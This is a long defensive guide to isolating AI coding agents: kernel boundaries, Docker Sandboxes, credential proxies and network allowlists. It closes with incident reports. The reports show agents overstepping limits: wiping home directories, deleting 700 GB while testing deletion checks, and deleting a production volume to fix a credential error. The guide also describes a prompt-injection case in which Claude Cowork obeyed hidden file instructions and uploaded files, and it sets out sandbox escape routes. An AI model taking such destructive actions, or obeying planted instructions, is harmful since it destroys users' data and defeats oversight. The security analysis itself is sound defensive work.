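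A microVM is not automatically safer than gVisor. gVisor's *Security Model* argues that a virtual machine's security depends on what the host exposes to it, because the code that emulates devices can be more complex than a simple system call. gVisor's developers have an interest in this argument, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov's results give it some support. They tested whether sandboxed code could reach 14 kernel features and device files associated with past exploits. It could reach 5 in gVisor, 11 in Daytona's container, and 7, 11 and 12 in the three microVM products.

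The count probably makes the microVMs look worse than they are, since many of these features belong to the guest's kernel, and an exploit there would leave the attacker inside the virtual machine. But Arrakis, the product that scored 12, also let ordinary programs in the guest open the interface for creating further virtual machines, which gives an attacker another interface to attack. Products with the same kind of boundary can differ a good deal, and the study does not rank them overall.

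A separate kernel does not fully isolate a sandbox from its host. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that a researcher used a flaw in the host's kernel to read host memory from inside Vercel's live microVM sandboxes, but took over a host only in the lab.

### What none of them protects

An agent can do a lot of harm without escaping the sandbox. It needs a writable copy of the project to change code, and it usually needs some network access to install packages. A separate kernel doesn't restrict either kind of access. According to gVisor's documentation, sandboxed programs can read and write mounted files and make network connections, much as they could in a standard container. Vercel warns that agents "only need one network path the security model failed to account for".

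Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, ran code in a virtual machine with an egress allowlist, the list of network destinations that sandboxed code may contact. The list had to include `api.anthropic.com` because the product cannot work without Claude. An outside report showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could carry hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the files through because it checked only the destination, which was on the list.

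Anthropic fixed this with a second proxy that rejects requests to the company's API unless they carry the virtual machine's own session token. Its engineers now treat each allowlist entry as permission to use every function at that address. This is a much better way to think about allowlists, because many services that developers need also accept uploads.

### Docker Sandboxes, layer by layer

Docker Sandboxes is a free product that runs each agent in its own microVM on the developer's computer. The whole agent runs inside the microVM, including the harness and its built-in file tools. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes five layers of protection of varying strength.

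Each Docker sandbox runs in a microVM with its own Linux kernel and cannot see the host's processes. The agent can act as an administrator inside the microVM using `sudo`, so it can install system packages, or ruin its own operating system, without affecting the host's. Docker relies on the hypervisor for containment, not on permissions inside the guest. Deleting the sandbox deletes the virtual machine and everything stored in it. The clipboard is one small route back to the host, because sandboxed processes can write text to it. A developer who later pastes into a terminal without looking could run an attacker's command, so Docker advises checking the clipboard before pasting.

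**Docker Engine.** The microVM contains its own copy of Docker's background service, so the agent doesn't need the host's Docker socket, an escape route that operating-system sandboxes have to block. Inside a Docker Sandbox, the agent can build images and start containers freely, and they all stay in the virtual machine. Local MCP servers that the developer registers through Docker's MCP gateway are an exception. They run on the host, and any containers they start use the host's Docker.

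**Network.** Sandboxes share no network with the host or with one another. All outgoing TCP traffic, including web requests and most database connections, passes through a proxy on the host that enforces the network policy. This applies even to programs that ignore proxy settings, so a database client that fails in Claude Code's built-in sandbox should work here if the policy allows its destination. Docker blocks most other traffic by default.

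The University of Cambridge's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes* describes how one group of developers sets this policy in a provisional trial. They start with the Balanced profile, which allows common development services and blocks everything else. Each project lists any extra domains in a small file in its repository, so colleagues can review a new domain as they would a code change. This seems better than letting exceptions build up on one person's laptop.

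**Workspace.** The developer can give the agent access to the project in three ways:

- In a direct mount, which `sbx run` uses by default, the agent can read and write the developer's actual project folder.
- In clone mode, Docker mounts the repository read-only and the agent works on a private copy inside the microVM. The developer then fetches its commits through Git and decides which to merge.
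- In a mountless sandbox, the agent gets no project folder from the host and starts with an empty one.

A direct mount protects the project less than Codex's or Claude Code's own sandbox. Both sandboxes make some sensitive files in the workspace read-only, including Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically. With a direct mount, the agent can change these files, and some may run on the host when the developer later commits code or opens the project in an editor. Changes to Git hooks are easy to miss because they don't appear in `git diff`. Docker tells users to treat files changed by the sandbox like a pull request from an untrusted contributor.

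Direct mounts also expose files outside the workspace if the project contains hard links to them. A hard link is a second name for the same file, so the agent can read and change the file through it.

Clone mode prevents the agent from writing to the original repository, but not from reading it. The read-only mount covers the entire repository folder, including files that Git ignores, so the agent can read passwords in an `.env` file.

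Docker Sandboxes uses a proxy on the host to add API keys to approved requests, so the keys never enter the microVM unless the user puts them there. By default, however, Docker also forwards the developer's SSH agent, a background program that holds private keys and uses them on request. Malicious code in the sandbox cannot copy a key, but it can use the SSH agent to log in to any server that accepts the key and that the network policy allows. Anyone who chose Docker Sandboxes to protect SSH access should turn this forwarding off unless the project needs it.

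In the earlier example, an agent tries to delete the user's documents, read an SSH key and send it to a stranger's server. If only the project folder is mounted, the sandbox contains neither the documents nor the key, so the agent can't delete or send them. Operating-system sandboxes also block the deletion, but by default only their network limit protects the key. The agent could still wipe a directly mounted project or send its `.env` file to an approved host that accepts uploads.

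Cambridge's guidance acknowledges these limits. It recommends the sandbox to protect the host and reduce the ways data can leave, and tells developers to keep reviewing the agent's changes before merging them.

Docker also offers the sandboxes as a hosted service. InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026) reports that the service uses the same commands as the local sandboxes, so developers can move work from their own machines to the cloud.

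### Dev containers, cloud sessions and separate computers

A dev container is a Docker container that VS Code or a compatible editor manages, with the project mounted inside. A team can keep the configuration in its repository so that everyone works in the same environment. If Claude Code runs there, its file tools, hooks and MCP servers are inside the container's boundary along with its shell commands.

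Anthropic publishes an example dev container with a firewall that blocks every destination not on an approved list, and considers this kind of setup suitable for unattended sessions that skip permission prompts. The firewall is important because Docker containers normally have open internet access. Claude Code also runs outside dev containers, so a company that wants to require them has to use its device management or software allowlisting tools.

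A cloud session moves the work off the developer's computer. Anthropic runs each session in an isolated virtual machine with a default network allowlist. A separate proxy keeps the user's GitHub token outside the machine and gives the session more limited credentials for the repository. An organisation that hosts sessions on its own infrastructure is responsible for all of these protections.

An agent in a cloud session cannot touch files on the developer's laptop, but it may still be able to do a lot through the repository. In August 2026, Willison asked Claude to test a microVM product from a cloud session. The session was a Firecracker microVM and could not start another inside it, so Claude added a temporary workflow to the repository that made GitHub's servers run the tests. This was a sensible way to finish the task, and Willison liked it. But an agent under an attacker's control could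 use the same access to run code on a second machine, where Anthropic's network allowlist would not apply.

Other cloud products keep a longer-lived machine for each project. *Fly’s new Sprites.dev addresses both developer sandboxes and API sandboxes* (Willison, 2026) describes Sprites, cloud environments from the hosting company Fly.io that keep their state between uses. The user can save a checkpoint and return to it, which makes damage inside the environment easy to undo.

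A developer can also run the agent on a spare computer. This computer shares neither a kernel nor a hypervisor with the main one, so escape bugs are not a concern. The agent could still contact other devices on a home or office network and use any account the developer had logged in to on the spare computer, so this setup works best with separate, limited accounts and a separate network. For most developers, a microVM probably provides most of the same protection with much less trouble.

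### Whether the agent itself belongs inside

Docker Sandboxes contain the entire agent. Claude Cowork began the same way, but Anthropic later moved part of it out.

Cowork's typical user is not a programmer and cannot judge whether a shell command is safe, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that didn't depend on user approvals. The first version ran in a full virtual machine, using Apple's virtualization framework on Macs and Microsoft's on Windows. It could access only two folders on the host, the one the user had selected and a `.claude` folder. The user's credentials stayed in the host's keychain.

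In the original Cowork, the agent loop also ran inside the virtual machine, and no program outside it could grant an exception that let a command run elsewhere. This was an advantage over Claude Code, whose harness sits outside the command sandbox and can run a command without it.

The weakness was reliability, because the agent couldn't start if the virtual machine failed to, which made the product unusable. Anthropic moved the agent loop onto the host and kept code execution in the virtual machine, so that Claude could still respond and help the user fix the problem.

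Anthropic also moved local MCP servers to the host. They had been hard to audit inside the virtual machine, and their dependencies tended to break when the virtual machine updated. Some had to run on the host because they worked with host processes such as databases.

Anthropic's engineers think that moving the agent loop weakens security only minimally, because the virtual machine still enforces file and network limits on the code the agent runs. For MCP servers, they argue that the change only matches how Claude Desktop, their chat application, already worked. Claude Desktop treats these servers like any other software a user might install, and administrators decide which ones to allow. The change doesn't affect remote MCP servers because they never ran on the user's machine.

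The argument about the agent loop is convincing for commands, since generated code still runs behind the same barrier, but Anthropic gives no test results. The harness now processes untrusted text on the user's own system, so a bug in it could expose more than the virtual machine. It must also send every command to the right place. Local MCP servers are the larger concern, because they now run without limits, as they do beside Claude Code's Bash sandbox, and an individual user has no administrator to vet them. The loss of protection therefore seems small for someone with no local MCP servers but could be large for someone with a powerful one.

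Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, proposes a similar split as a general pattern. The agent runs on the host and sends its commands to a separate sandbox, which may be on the same computer. The sandbox can access only the folders the user has mounted, and has no network access unless the user sets up a proxy with a list of allowed hosts. Willison and the AI research lab Prime Radiant released three prototypes in November 2026. One runs Linux in a PC emulator built with WebAssembly, another uses Apple Containers, and the third uses the virtual machine program QEMU. All three accept the same requests, so users can combine any of them with Claude Code, Codex or a smaller agent called Pi.

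Willison prefers this split to running the agent inside the sandbox, as Sprites does, because the agent can't modify itself or its immediate environment, and the boundary is easier to audit. The harness also contacts the model from the host, so sandboxed commands don't need access to the model provider. Blocking that access would close the route by which files left Cowork, at least for commands.

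For unattended Claude Code sessions, Anthropic instead recommends putting the whole process inside a boundary. The two recommendations are compatible because where the harness runs matters less than where its tools act. In Willison's simplest example, the user turns off Pi's built-in tools so that both file operations and commands go through the sandbox. If someone connected Claude Code to an external sandbox but left its normal file tools and MCP servers active, those would still act on the host. Any hook that a sandboxed command had added to the project's `.claude` folder would also run on the host.

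### How each model handles five threats

The table assumes that the developer has mounted only the project and, except where noted, uses default settings. The workspace is better protected only when the agent works on a copy, however strong the kernel boundary is.

| Model | Accidental deletion on the host | Damage to the workspace | Theft of credentials | Data leaks | Kernel flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
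| Host execution | Possible anywhere the user can write | Possible | Everything the user can read is exposed | No limit | Commands use the host's kernel |
| Operating-system sandbox for commands | Blocked for commands outside permitted folders | Possible, except for a few protected files | Most keys are readable, so protection depends on the network limit | Codex blocks the network; Claude Code's limit depends on the approval mode | Commands use the host's kernel |
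| Operating-system sandbox around the whole agent | Also blocked for file tools, hooks and local MCP servers | Possible, except for a few protected files | Most keys are readable unless the user blocks them | Possible through allowed hosts | The agent uses the host's kernel |
| Dev container with a firewall | Files outside the project are absent | Possible | Only secrets in the project or container are exposed | Possible through allowed hosts | One flaw in the shared kernel may be enough to escape |
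| gVisor container | Files outside the project are absent | Possible | Only secrets in the project or container are exposed | Needs a separate network policy | Escape requires flaws in both the Sentry and the host's kernel |
| Docker Sandboxes, direct mount | Files outside the project are absent, apart from hard-linked ones | Possible, including to Git hooks | API keys stay outside; `.env` is readable and the SSH agent usable | Possible through allowed hosts | Separate kernel |
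| Docker Sandboxes, clone mode | Files outside the repository are absent | The original is read-only | Same as for a direct mount | Possible through allowed hosts | Separate kernel |
| Agent on the host, commands in a virtual machine | Blocked for commands, but not for local MCP servers | Possible if the mount is writable | Commands see only mounted secrets; MCP servers may see more | Commands can use allowed hosts; MCP servers have no such limit | Separate kernel for commands only |
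| Cloud session | Host files are out of reach | Affects a copy, and possibly the remote repository | The GitHub token stays outside; other secrets in the session are exposed | Possible through allowed hosts | Separate kernel on the provider's hardware |
| Separate computer | Main computer's files are out of reach | Affects a copy, and possibly the remote repository | Logins on that computer are exposed | No limit unless the developer adds one | A flaw exposes only that computer |

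## What has to be let through: files, credentials, network and local services

A developer might be working on a JavaScript web application that gets some of its packages from the company's private registry on GitHub Packages and runs its PostgreSQL database with Docker Compose, a tool for starting groups of containers. The developer previews the pages in a browser and keeps the code on GitHub. An agent confined to the project folder could edit the application, but it couldn't install the private packages, start the database, show anyone the result or push a branch. The developer therefore has to grant exceptions, and each one restores some of the access that the sandbox removed.

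An operating-system sandbox such as Claude Code's has to allow access to tools and services on the host. A microVM such as a Docker Sandbox can run its own copies of many of them, so it often needs fewer exceptions.

### Folders outside the project

The application might import a library from a neighbouring folder, and tools such as npm and Terraform may write caches or settings elsewhere in the home directory. Claude Code users can add a folder to the session or allow writes to one path, and Codex users can add workspace roots to a permission profile. Docker Sandboxes mount any extra folders the developer names at launch.

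Often the agent only needs to read the extra folder. In Claude Code's sandbox, this usually needs no extra permission, because commands can already read most of the disk. Adding the folder to the session would also make it writable. A Docker Sandbox has no access to the folder until someone mounts it, but the University of Cambridge guide shows how to mount it read-only by adding `:ro` to the path. Anthropic's Claude Cowork has another option, which lets the agent read and change files but not delete them.

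Write access is riskier when a folder contains programs. Apache Magpie, a project that publishes a hardened Claude Code setup, describes one such case in its guide *Sandbox troubleshooting*. Magpie lets sandboxed commands write to the cache of uv, a Python package manager, but only read the folder that holds uv's installed Python versions and tools, because developers run those from their own terminals without a sandbox. Developers therefore have to install each new Python version by hand.

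OpenAI uses a broader grant for its own staff, making all of `~/development` writable (OpenAI, 2026). This reduces approval prompts when work spans several projects, but a bad command in one project could damage every other project in that folder.

### Package registries, and what an allowlist entry permits

To install the application's packages, npm has to contact `registry.npmjs.org` for public ones and `npm.pkg.github.com` for private ones. Claude Code users can allowlist these hosts in advance or approve them when a command first needs them. In auto mode, an approval covers only one command and ends when that command finishes. This limits access well, since an install may need a registry for a minute and the tests may not need it at all.

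An allowlist entry for a package registry permits more than downloads. By default, Claude Code's proxy checks the name of the requested host and then relays encrypted traffic without decrypting it, so it can't distinguish a download from an upload, or one account from another. The entry therefore permits anything the registry allows the logged-in user to do, which can include publishing packages, and the login may be one that an attacker supplied.

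This is how files left Claude Cowork through `api.anthropic.com`, under an attacker's key. Anthropic could not easily have caught the upload on its servers, because a request from Cowork looks the same there as one from any other customer. The company therefore put the proxy that checks for the session's token inside the virtual machine. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from other addresses.

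After the fix, the sandbox allows requests to the approved address only if they use the current session's token. Anthropic could do this because it controls both the sandbox and the service. A company can't issue session tokens for GitHub or npm in the same way, but it can use a proxy that controls which login each request carries. Docker's proxy overwrites the login header on requests to services it manages, which should also stop an attacker's key from working there.

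OpenAI's internal configuration allows `*.openai.com`, requires approval for unfamiliar domains and blocks the text-sharing site pastebin.com, an obvious route for leaking data. But the allowed addresses include OpenAI's own API, which accepts file uploads from anyone with a key. Unless OpenAI has another control that checks the account, allowing `*.openai.com` seems to create the same problem that Anthropic had.

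Anthropic warns that code can sometimes get around host name filtering by using an approved name to reach a different site behind the same network provider, a technique called domain fronting. A proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic can catch this, but it takes more work to run and some programs reject its certificates.

### Credentials and credential proxies

The private registry also needs a login. The simplest method is to put a GitHub token in an environment variable or in npm's configuration file, where any package's install script can read it. A credential proxy keeps the token outside the sandbox and adds it to approved requests. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes the process for private npm packages:

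1. On the host, the developer registers a secret for the address `npm.pkg.github.com` and the variable `NODE_AUTH_TOKEN`. Docker can get the token from GitHub's command-line tool, `gh`, when it needs it.
2. Docker generates a placeholder. Inside the sandbox, `NODE_AUTH_TOKEN` contains this placeholder, not the token.
3. npm sends the placeholder in a request header, just as it would send a real token.
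4. The proxy on the host checks the destination. If it matches the registered address, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the token and forwards the request over an encrypted connection.
5. GitHub returns the package. The proxy masks any copies of the token that it recognises in the response, then passes the response to npm.

If a malicious package sends the placeholder to another server, the attacker gets a useless string. Docker says it can't guarantee catching every copy of a secret in a response, because a service might split or transform the secret.

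Claude Code has a similar feature called masking. Users must first turn on an experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt traffic. If they forget, the server receives the placeholder and the login fails, which is inconvenient but safe. Users can also mask one part of a credential file by giving a pattern that identifies the secret. A mistake here is less safe, because if the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code by default leaves the real file readable on Linux. On a Mac, it normally blocks the whole file, so tools that log in with that file stop working.

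Cloud credentials can be harder to replace with placeholders. Tools that use AWS sign requests with the secret key instead of sending the key, so a request signed with a placeholder has the wrong signature. Claude Code's proxy recomputes the signature with the real key, but can't do this for some requests, including streaming uploads.

#### What a credential proxy cannot stop

A credential proxy prevents code in the sandbox from copying a token and using it elsewhere, so an attacker loses access when the developer deletes the sandbox. But the proxy adds the token to every request that fits its rule, whether the request comes from npm or a malicious package. Any code in the sandbox can therefore do whatever the token permits at the address the rule covers.

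GitHub's `read:packages` permission is enough to install packages from the private registry. Docker's example gets its token from `gh auth token`, which returns whatever token the developer uses for GitHub's command-line tool. If that token can also publish packages, malicious code in the sandbox could publish a package under the company's name without seeing the token. A separate token that can only read packages avoids this.

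Pushing code raises the same problem with higher stakes. Docker's *Authenticate command-line tools* shows how a stored GitHub token lets the agent open pull requests and issues from inside the sandbox. The proxy adds this token to requests to hosts including `github.com`, `api.github.com` and `gist.github.com`. A developer who only wanted the agent to push one branch may have let it change every repository the token covers. A push can also run code on other machines, as happened when Claude used a GitHub workflow to run tests for Willison.

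A proxy that parses Git requests can give an agent less access than the GitHub token itself allows. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, Anthropic's proxy checks the contents of each Git request before it attaches the real GitHub token, for example to confirm that the request pushes only to the configured branch. LangChain's *How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes* describes a rule that adds a GitHub token only to requests for certain paths in GitHub's API. One of its example paths, `/repos/*`, still covers most of what the API can do to a repository, so path rules help only if they are narrow.

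A forwarded SSH agent usually can't limit access by branch, so it grants all the access the key has. Blocking `~/.ssh` may also break SSH commit signing, because Git needs to read the public key file there. Apache Magpie's fix allows reads of that one `.pub` file and keeps the rest of the folder blocked.

A credential proxy also can't protect secrets that are already in the project. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* says its layers of protection don't cover these secrets, because the agent's Read tool can open the files.

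### Localhost ports and databases

Programs on the same computer can reach each other through the address localhost. The application's tests use it to connect to PostgreSQL, and the browser uses it to reach the development server.

On a Mac, the Claude Code setting `allowLocalBinding` lets sandboxed commands listen on ports and connect to any port on localhost, which exposes every other service there. Anthropic warns that a local service without a password, such as a debugger, could act outside the sandbox on a command's behalf. Apache Magpie's guide treats localhost access as adding little risk because no traffic leaves the host. That is true of the connection itself, but Anthropic's warning seems the better one to follow for a developer who runs many local services. A sandboxed server may also accept connections from other machines if it listens on more than the local address.

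On Linux, each sandboxed command has its own private localhost. A test command can start a database and connect to it, but it can't connect directly to one on the host. The developer's browser also can't reach a server inside the sandbox. Anthropic's solution is to run commands that need host services outside the sandbox. For a test suite, this would give full permissions to the agent's code and every library it imports, which defeats much of the sandbox's purpose. If the project can run PostgreSQL without Docker, a script that starts a temporary database and then runs the tests can run inside the sandbox.

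A remote database is harder to reach because most database clients ignore Claude Code's proxy, so they fail even if the host is on the allowlist. Anthropic suggests excluding one script from the sandbox and adding a rule that makes Claude Code ask before each run. The developer should read the script each time the prompt appears, since Claude may have edited it.

A Docker Sandbox needs narrower permissions here. Docker's *Develop and test locally* explains that the agent can start the database inside the microVM, where the tests can reach it. For the preview, the developer publishes one port, so `localhost:8080` on the host forwards to port 3000 in the sandbox. Docker accepts these connections only from the host. If the agent needs a service on the host, the network policy can allow access to that service's port alone.

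With either kind of sandbox, the preview browser runs outside it, so scripts in the previewed page can contact addresses that the sandbox's network rules would block. A separate browser profile protects the developer's logins but doesn't restrict where the page can connect.

### The Docker socket

With an operating-system sandbox, `docker compose up` needs access to the host's Docker socket, the escape route described earlier. How much the socket exposes depends on which host folders the Docker service can share with containers. Apache Magpie notes that a default installation of Podman, an alternative to Docker, can share everything under `/Users` on a Mac.

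Anthropic's documentation recommends running the Docker commands that the developer needs, such as `docker compose *`, outside Claude Code's sandbox. But Docker Compose takes its instructions from a workspace file that Claude can edit, so a reviewer who sees only `docker compose up` doesn't know what it will start. Codex users can open the Docker socket directly with a setting that OpenAI tells them to use sparingly.

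Apache Magpie rejects both approaches and uses a gateway, a program that runs outside the sandbox, holds the only connection to the Docker service and checks every request against a policy. The gateway blocks requests to mount folders outside an approved list or to act on other projects' containers. If it blocks a request, the agent has to stop and tell the user rather than look for another route.

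The gateway breaks some ordinary work. It blocks builds that use Docker's current build system, because it can't inspect the data stream that system uses, and it blocks tools that pass the Docker socket into a container. The development tool for Apache Airflow, a large open-source project, runs into both limits. The example application should have less trouble, since PostgreSQL comes as an image that is already built. On Linux, however, Claude Code's filter can't allow only the gateway's socket, so the user has to allow all sockets and then hide the dangerous ones with file rules.

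Inside a Docker Sandbox, the same command uses the microVM's own Docker service and needs no access to the host's. This is probably the strongest practical argument for using a microVM in projects that depend heavily on containers.

### MCP servers, the clipboard, graphics processors and desktop tools

Developers add MCP servers so that an agent can query a database, read an issue tracker or control a browser. Local servers normally run on the host with the developer's full access, even when the agent runs in a Docker Sandbox. Developers can run a single server inside Anthropic's sandbox runtime, or give it an account with few permissions, such as one that can only read a test database. Anthropic notes that developers can inspect a local server's code and pin its version, whereas a remote server's operator can change its behaviour after developers have approved it.

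An agent may use the clipboard to hand over text or to read a screenshot. Programs such as `pbcopy` can fail inside Claude Code's sandbox, so Anthropic suggests asking Claude to print the text and then using the `/copy` command, which runs outside the sandbox. Docker Sandboxes can't read text from the host's clipboard. They can read images if the user turns this on, but that could expose whatever image the user copied last.

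Machine learning projects may need a graphics processor. Docker has a separate setup for Linux hosts with NVIDIA hardware. Access to a physical device probably gives hostile code more driver software to attack. If the agent only needs to query a local model, the developer can avoid giving the sandbox access to the device by running the model on the host and opening its port to the sandbox.

Desktop tools are the hardest to accommodate. A Linux microVM can't run Apple's Xcode, so iPhone development has to happen on the Mac itself. On a Mac, `open` and some browser-based logins need Apple Events, which Claude Code's sandbox blocks. Allowing Apple Events would let commands escape the sandbox, so it is usually safer for the developer to open the page or log in by hand.

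#### Tools that fail inside Claude Code's sandbox

| Tool | What goes wrong | Workaround |
|---|---|---|
| Jest, a test runner, when it uses the file-watching program watchman | Tests hang or fail | Run `jest --no-watchman` |
| `gh`, `gcloud` and `terraform` on a Mac | Certificate checks can fail | Run only the needed commands outside the sandbox |
| Most database clients and plain `ssh` | They ignore the proxy | Start the service in the same sandboxed command, or exclude one reviewed script |
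| Git over SSH on a Mac | Git can't log in to the sandbox's proxy | Use an HTTPS address for the repository |
| `docker` | It can't work inside the sandbox | Use a checked gateway or a microVM |
| Git hooks kept in a blocked home folder | Git skips them without an error | Allow reads of the hooks folder |

Apache Magpie's stricter setup blocks most of the home directory, including where some users keep their Git hooks. Git skips any hook it can't find, so the agent's commits succeed without the usual checks. The developer may only find out when the project's automated tests fail later.

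OpenAI and Anthropic give different advice about tools that need more access than the sandbox allows. OpenAI's documentation suggests that it is often better to let particular commands run outside the sandbox than to widen it for everything. Anthropic prefers to keep the tool inside and add only the folder or host it needs. The right choice depends on what the command does. `gh pr view` shows a pull request and doesn't run the project's code, so running it outside the sandbox adds limited risk. `npm test` runs whatever the agent has written, so it should stay inside.

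Even read-only commands can reveal secrets. OpenAI's internal rules let Codex run `kubectl get` outside the sandbox without approval to inspect Kubernetes, a system for running containers on servers. The rule covers every command that begins with those words, so if the developer's account can read passwords stored in the cluster, the agent probably can too.

Exclusions can also be frustrating to use. Claude Code applies them only when every command on the line matches, and output redirection keeps the whole line inside the sandbox. Apache Magpie found that `gh pr view` ran outside as intended, but a `gh` command piped into another program ran inside and failed. This errs on the side of safety, but a developer who doesn't know the rule may turn off the sandbox in response.

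### The grants for the example application

With Claude Code's operating-system sandbox, the developer needs to grant the following:

| Task | Usual grant | Narrowest safe version |
|---|---|---|
| Install private packages | The two registry hosts and a GitHub token | The same hosts, with a masked token that can only read packages and only works at the private registry |
| Run the database | `docker compose` outside the sandbox | The developer starts a test database, and tests on a Mac reach it through localhost; on Linux, the sandboxed test command starts its own |
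| Preview in a browser | On a Mac, access to localhost; on Linux, a server outside the sandbox | On a Mac, the same access with other local services stopped; on Linux, the developer reviews the code and starts the server |
| Push to GitHub | `git push` outside the sandbox, or a GitHub token inside it | The agent commits, and the developer reviews the changes and pushes them |

In a Docker Sandbox, two of the four tasks need only small grants or none:

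| Task | Usual grant | Narrowest safe version |
|---|---|---|
| Install private packages | The two registry hosts and a token that the proxy adds | The same hosts, with a token that can only read packages, registered for this sandbox alone |
| Run the database | None on the host | The same, with test data only |
| Preview in a browser | One published port | The same port, opened in a separate browser profile and closed afterwards |
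| Push to GitHub | A stored GitHub token or the forwarded SSH agent | Neither; the agent works in clone mode, and the developer fetches, reviews and pushes its commits |

In both cases, it is safest for the developer to push the changes. This adds little work, because someone should review them anyway. It doesn't suit an agent that works overnight and opens its own pull requests. That agent needs a token limited to one repository, ideally behind a proxy that also restricts which branches it can push to.

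The Linux preview is the weakest entry because a review may miss something, and the server then runs the agent's code with the developer's full permissions. A developer who needs both a preview and a database on Linux would probably do better with a microVM than with a long list of exceptions.

### Files that programs on the host read later

Most source files do nothing until someone runs the application, but programs on the host read some files as configuration, which can include commands to run. As with the Git hooks and settings files described earlier, a sandboxed command can write to such a file without escaping the sandbox, and a host program may then run what it wrote with the developer's full permissions.

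Besides the project's settings, hooks and shell startup files, Claude Code's sandbox blocks writes to some less obvious places:

- The project's Claude Code skills and commands, and any Claude Code settings in the folders above the project.
- Files that would make Git treat the project folder itself as the inside of a repository and could lead it to read settings from there.
- Most of `~/.claude`, which holds the user's settings for every project.

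Users can't exempt individual protected files; to lift the protection, they have to turn off file isolation altogether. Vaughan (2026) notes in *Codex CLI Permission Profiles* that Codex's protection of `.git` extends to the pointer files that tell Git where to find a repository. One of OpenAI's sample profiles also makes `.devcontainer` read-only, because an editor can build and start a container from the files in it.

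These protections sometimes block legitimate work. If a colleague's branch changes a file in `.claude/skills`, for example, `git merge` can fail inside the sandbox because Git can't replace the old version. The developer then has to run the merge outside the sandbox.

Docker Sandboxes with a direct mount rely on the developer to check such files. Docker's review list includes the project's build files and its automated workflows, which run when someone pushes.

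Build files have to stay writable in any sandbox. The example application's `package.json` defines the commands that npm runs, and its Compose file defines the containers that Docker starts. When the developer runs `npm run dev` or `docker compose up` on the host, those commands use whatever the agent last wrote in these files. The developer can avoid this by continuing to run the application inside the sandbox after the agent finishes, and reviewing both files before using them elsewhere.

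Plain text can also have a delayed effect. Claude Code reads `CLAUDE.md`, a file of project instructions, at the start of each session. Anthropic's engineers warn that the agent would reload instructions planted in such a file every time it starts, possibly in a session with more access than the one in which they first appeared.

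## Case reports: what went wrong, and whether isolation would have helped

Since 2025, developers and companies have published accounts of coding agents that deleted home directories, wiped production databases or helped attackers steal keys. Restricting where commands could write would have prevented some of these losses. In others, a sandbox on the developer's computer would have made little difference because the agent used production credentials.

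### Deletions on the developer's own computer

In December 2025, a Reddit user asked Claude Code to clean up packages in an old repository. Claude ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, which it later found in the log and identified as the cause of the damage, in a reply quoted by Willison (2025). The first three names look like project folders, but the shell expands `~/` to the user's home directory, so the command deleted that too. According to Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* (2026), which also advertises the company's sandboxes, the user lost the desktop, the documents and the keychain in which macOS stores passwords. Recovery was impossible because the drive had already cleared the freed space.

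It isn't clear whether the user approved this command. Adversa AI, a security company with its own table of incidents, lists the state of the safeguards as "not stated". An attentive user could have caught the mistake in an approval prompt because, unlike the dangers behind `npm test`, it is visible in the command. Claude Code's optional sandbox would have blocked the deletion outside the project even if the user had missed the mistake.

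The permissions of an ordinary user account don't help much here, because they protect system files, which are the easiest part of the computer to reinstall, but not the user's own files. Docker also describes a case from October 2025 in which Claude Code started a deletion at the top of developer Mike Wolak's Linux file system. The log filled with "Permission denied" errors for system folders such as `/bin` and `/etc`, but the deletion removed every file Wolak owned.

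In the best-known case of this kind, the investor Matt Shumer lost most of the files in the home directory of a Mac while using Codex on July 10, 2026, a day after OpenAI released GPT-5.6. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* records that Codex was doing a cleanup task in a high-autonomy mode called Ultra. A sub-agent reviewing the work expanded the variable `$HOME` wrongly and ran `rm -rf` on the whole home directory. Shumer stopped it partway through.

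Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, investigated "a handful of reports" of such deletions. He explained in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) that they most commonly happened in full-access mode, with neither the sandbox nor automatic review. The model tried to point `$HOME`, which holds the path of the home directory, to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home directory by mistake. Deleting a temporary folder is a normal last step in a task, so the same command could be harmless or disastrous depending on whether the change to `$HOME` had taken effect. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* links this explanation to Shumer's loss.

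Codex's default sandbox would have blocked the deletion. OpenAI responded by planning new instructions for the model, steering users towards safer modes and adding safeguards to the harness, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026). *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) notes that OpenAI had documented related behaviour in tests before the release.

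In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user explains why they turned off the default sandbox. Codex couldn't create files in it without running Python scripts, so the user switched to full access. That worked for a day, and then about 240 GB of files disappeared from one drive. A write limit would probably have prevented the loss, but the user had removed it to get ordinary work done.

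An August 2026 case shows how easily someone can mistake separate folders for a sandbox. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes how Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude to write a script to stop agents leaving junk in `/tmp`. The script was meant to give each agent its own folder there and delete the folder afterwards. Claude started a second copy of itself to check the script. Anthropic's harness flagged the script as risky and switched the work to older models, ending with Opus 4.8. While testing the deletion checks, Opus 4.8 deleted 700 GB of Guillemot's data, including a week's work.

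Guillemot's script specified where agents should put their files, but nothing outside the agents stopped them from deleting files elsewhere. The safe place to test such a script is a container or virtual machine that holds no real data. Windows junctions add another risk because they make one folder appear inside another. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports one such case. An enforced write limit should still protect files outside the workspace, because Windows checks permissions on the files themselves, whichever path leads to them.

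### Production systems

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. On April 24, 2026, its agent was working in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it ran into a credential error. The agent was Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude Opus 4.6. The founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes what followed:

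1. The agent tried to fix the error by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.
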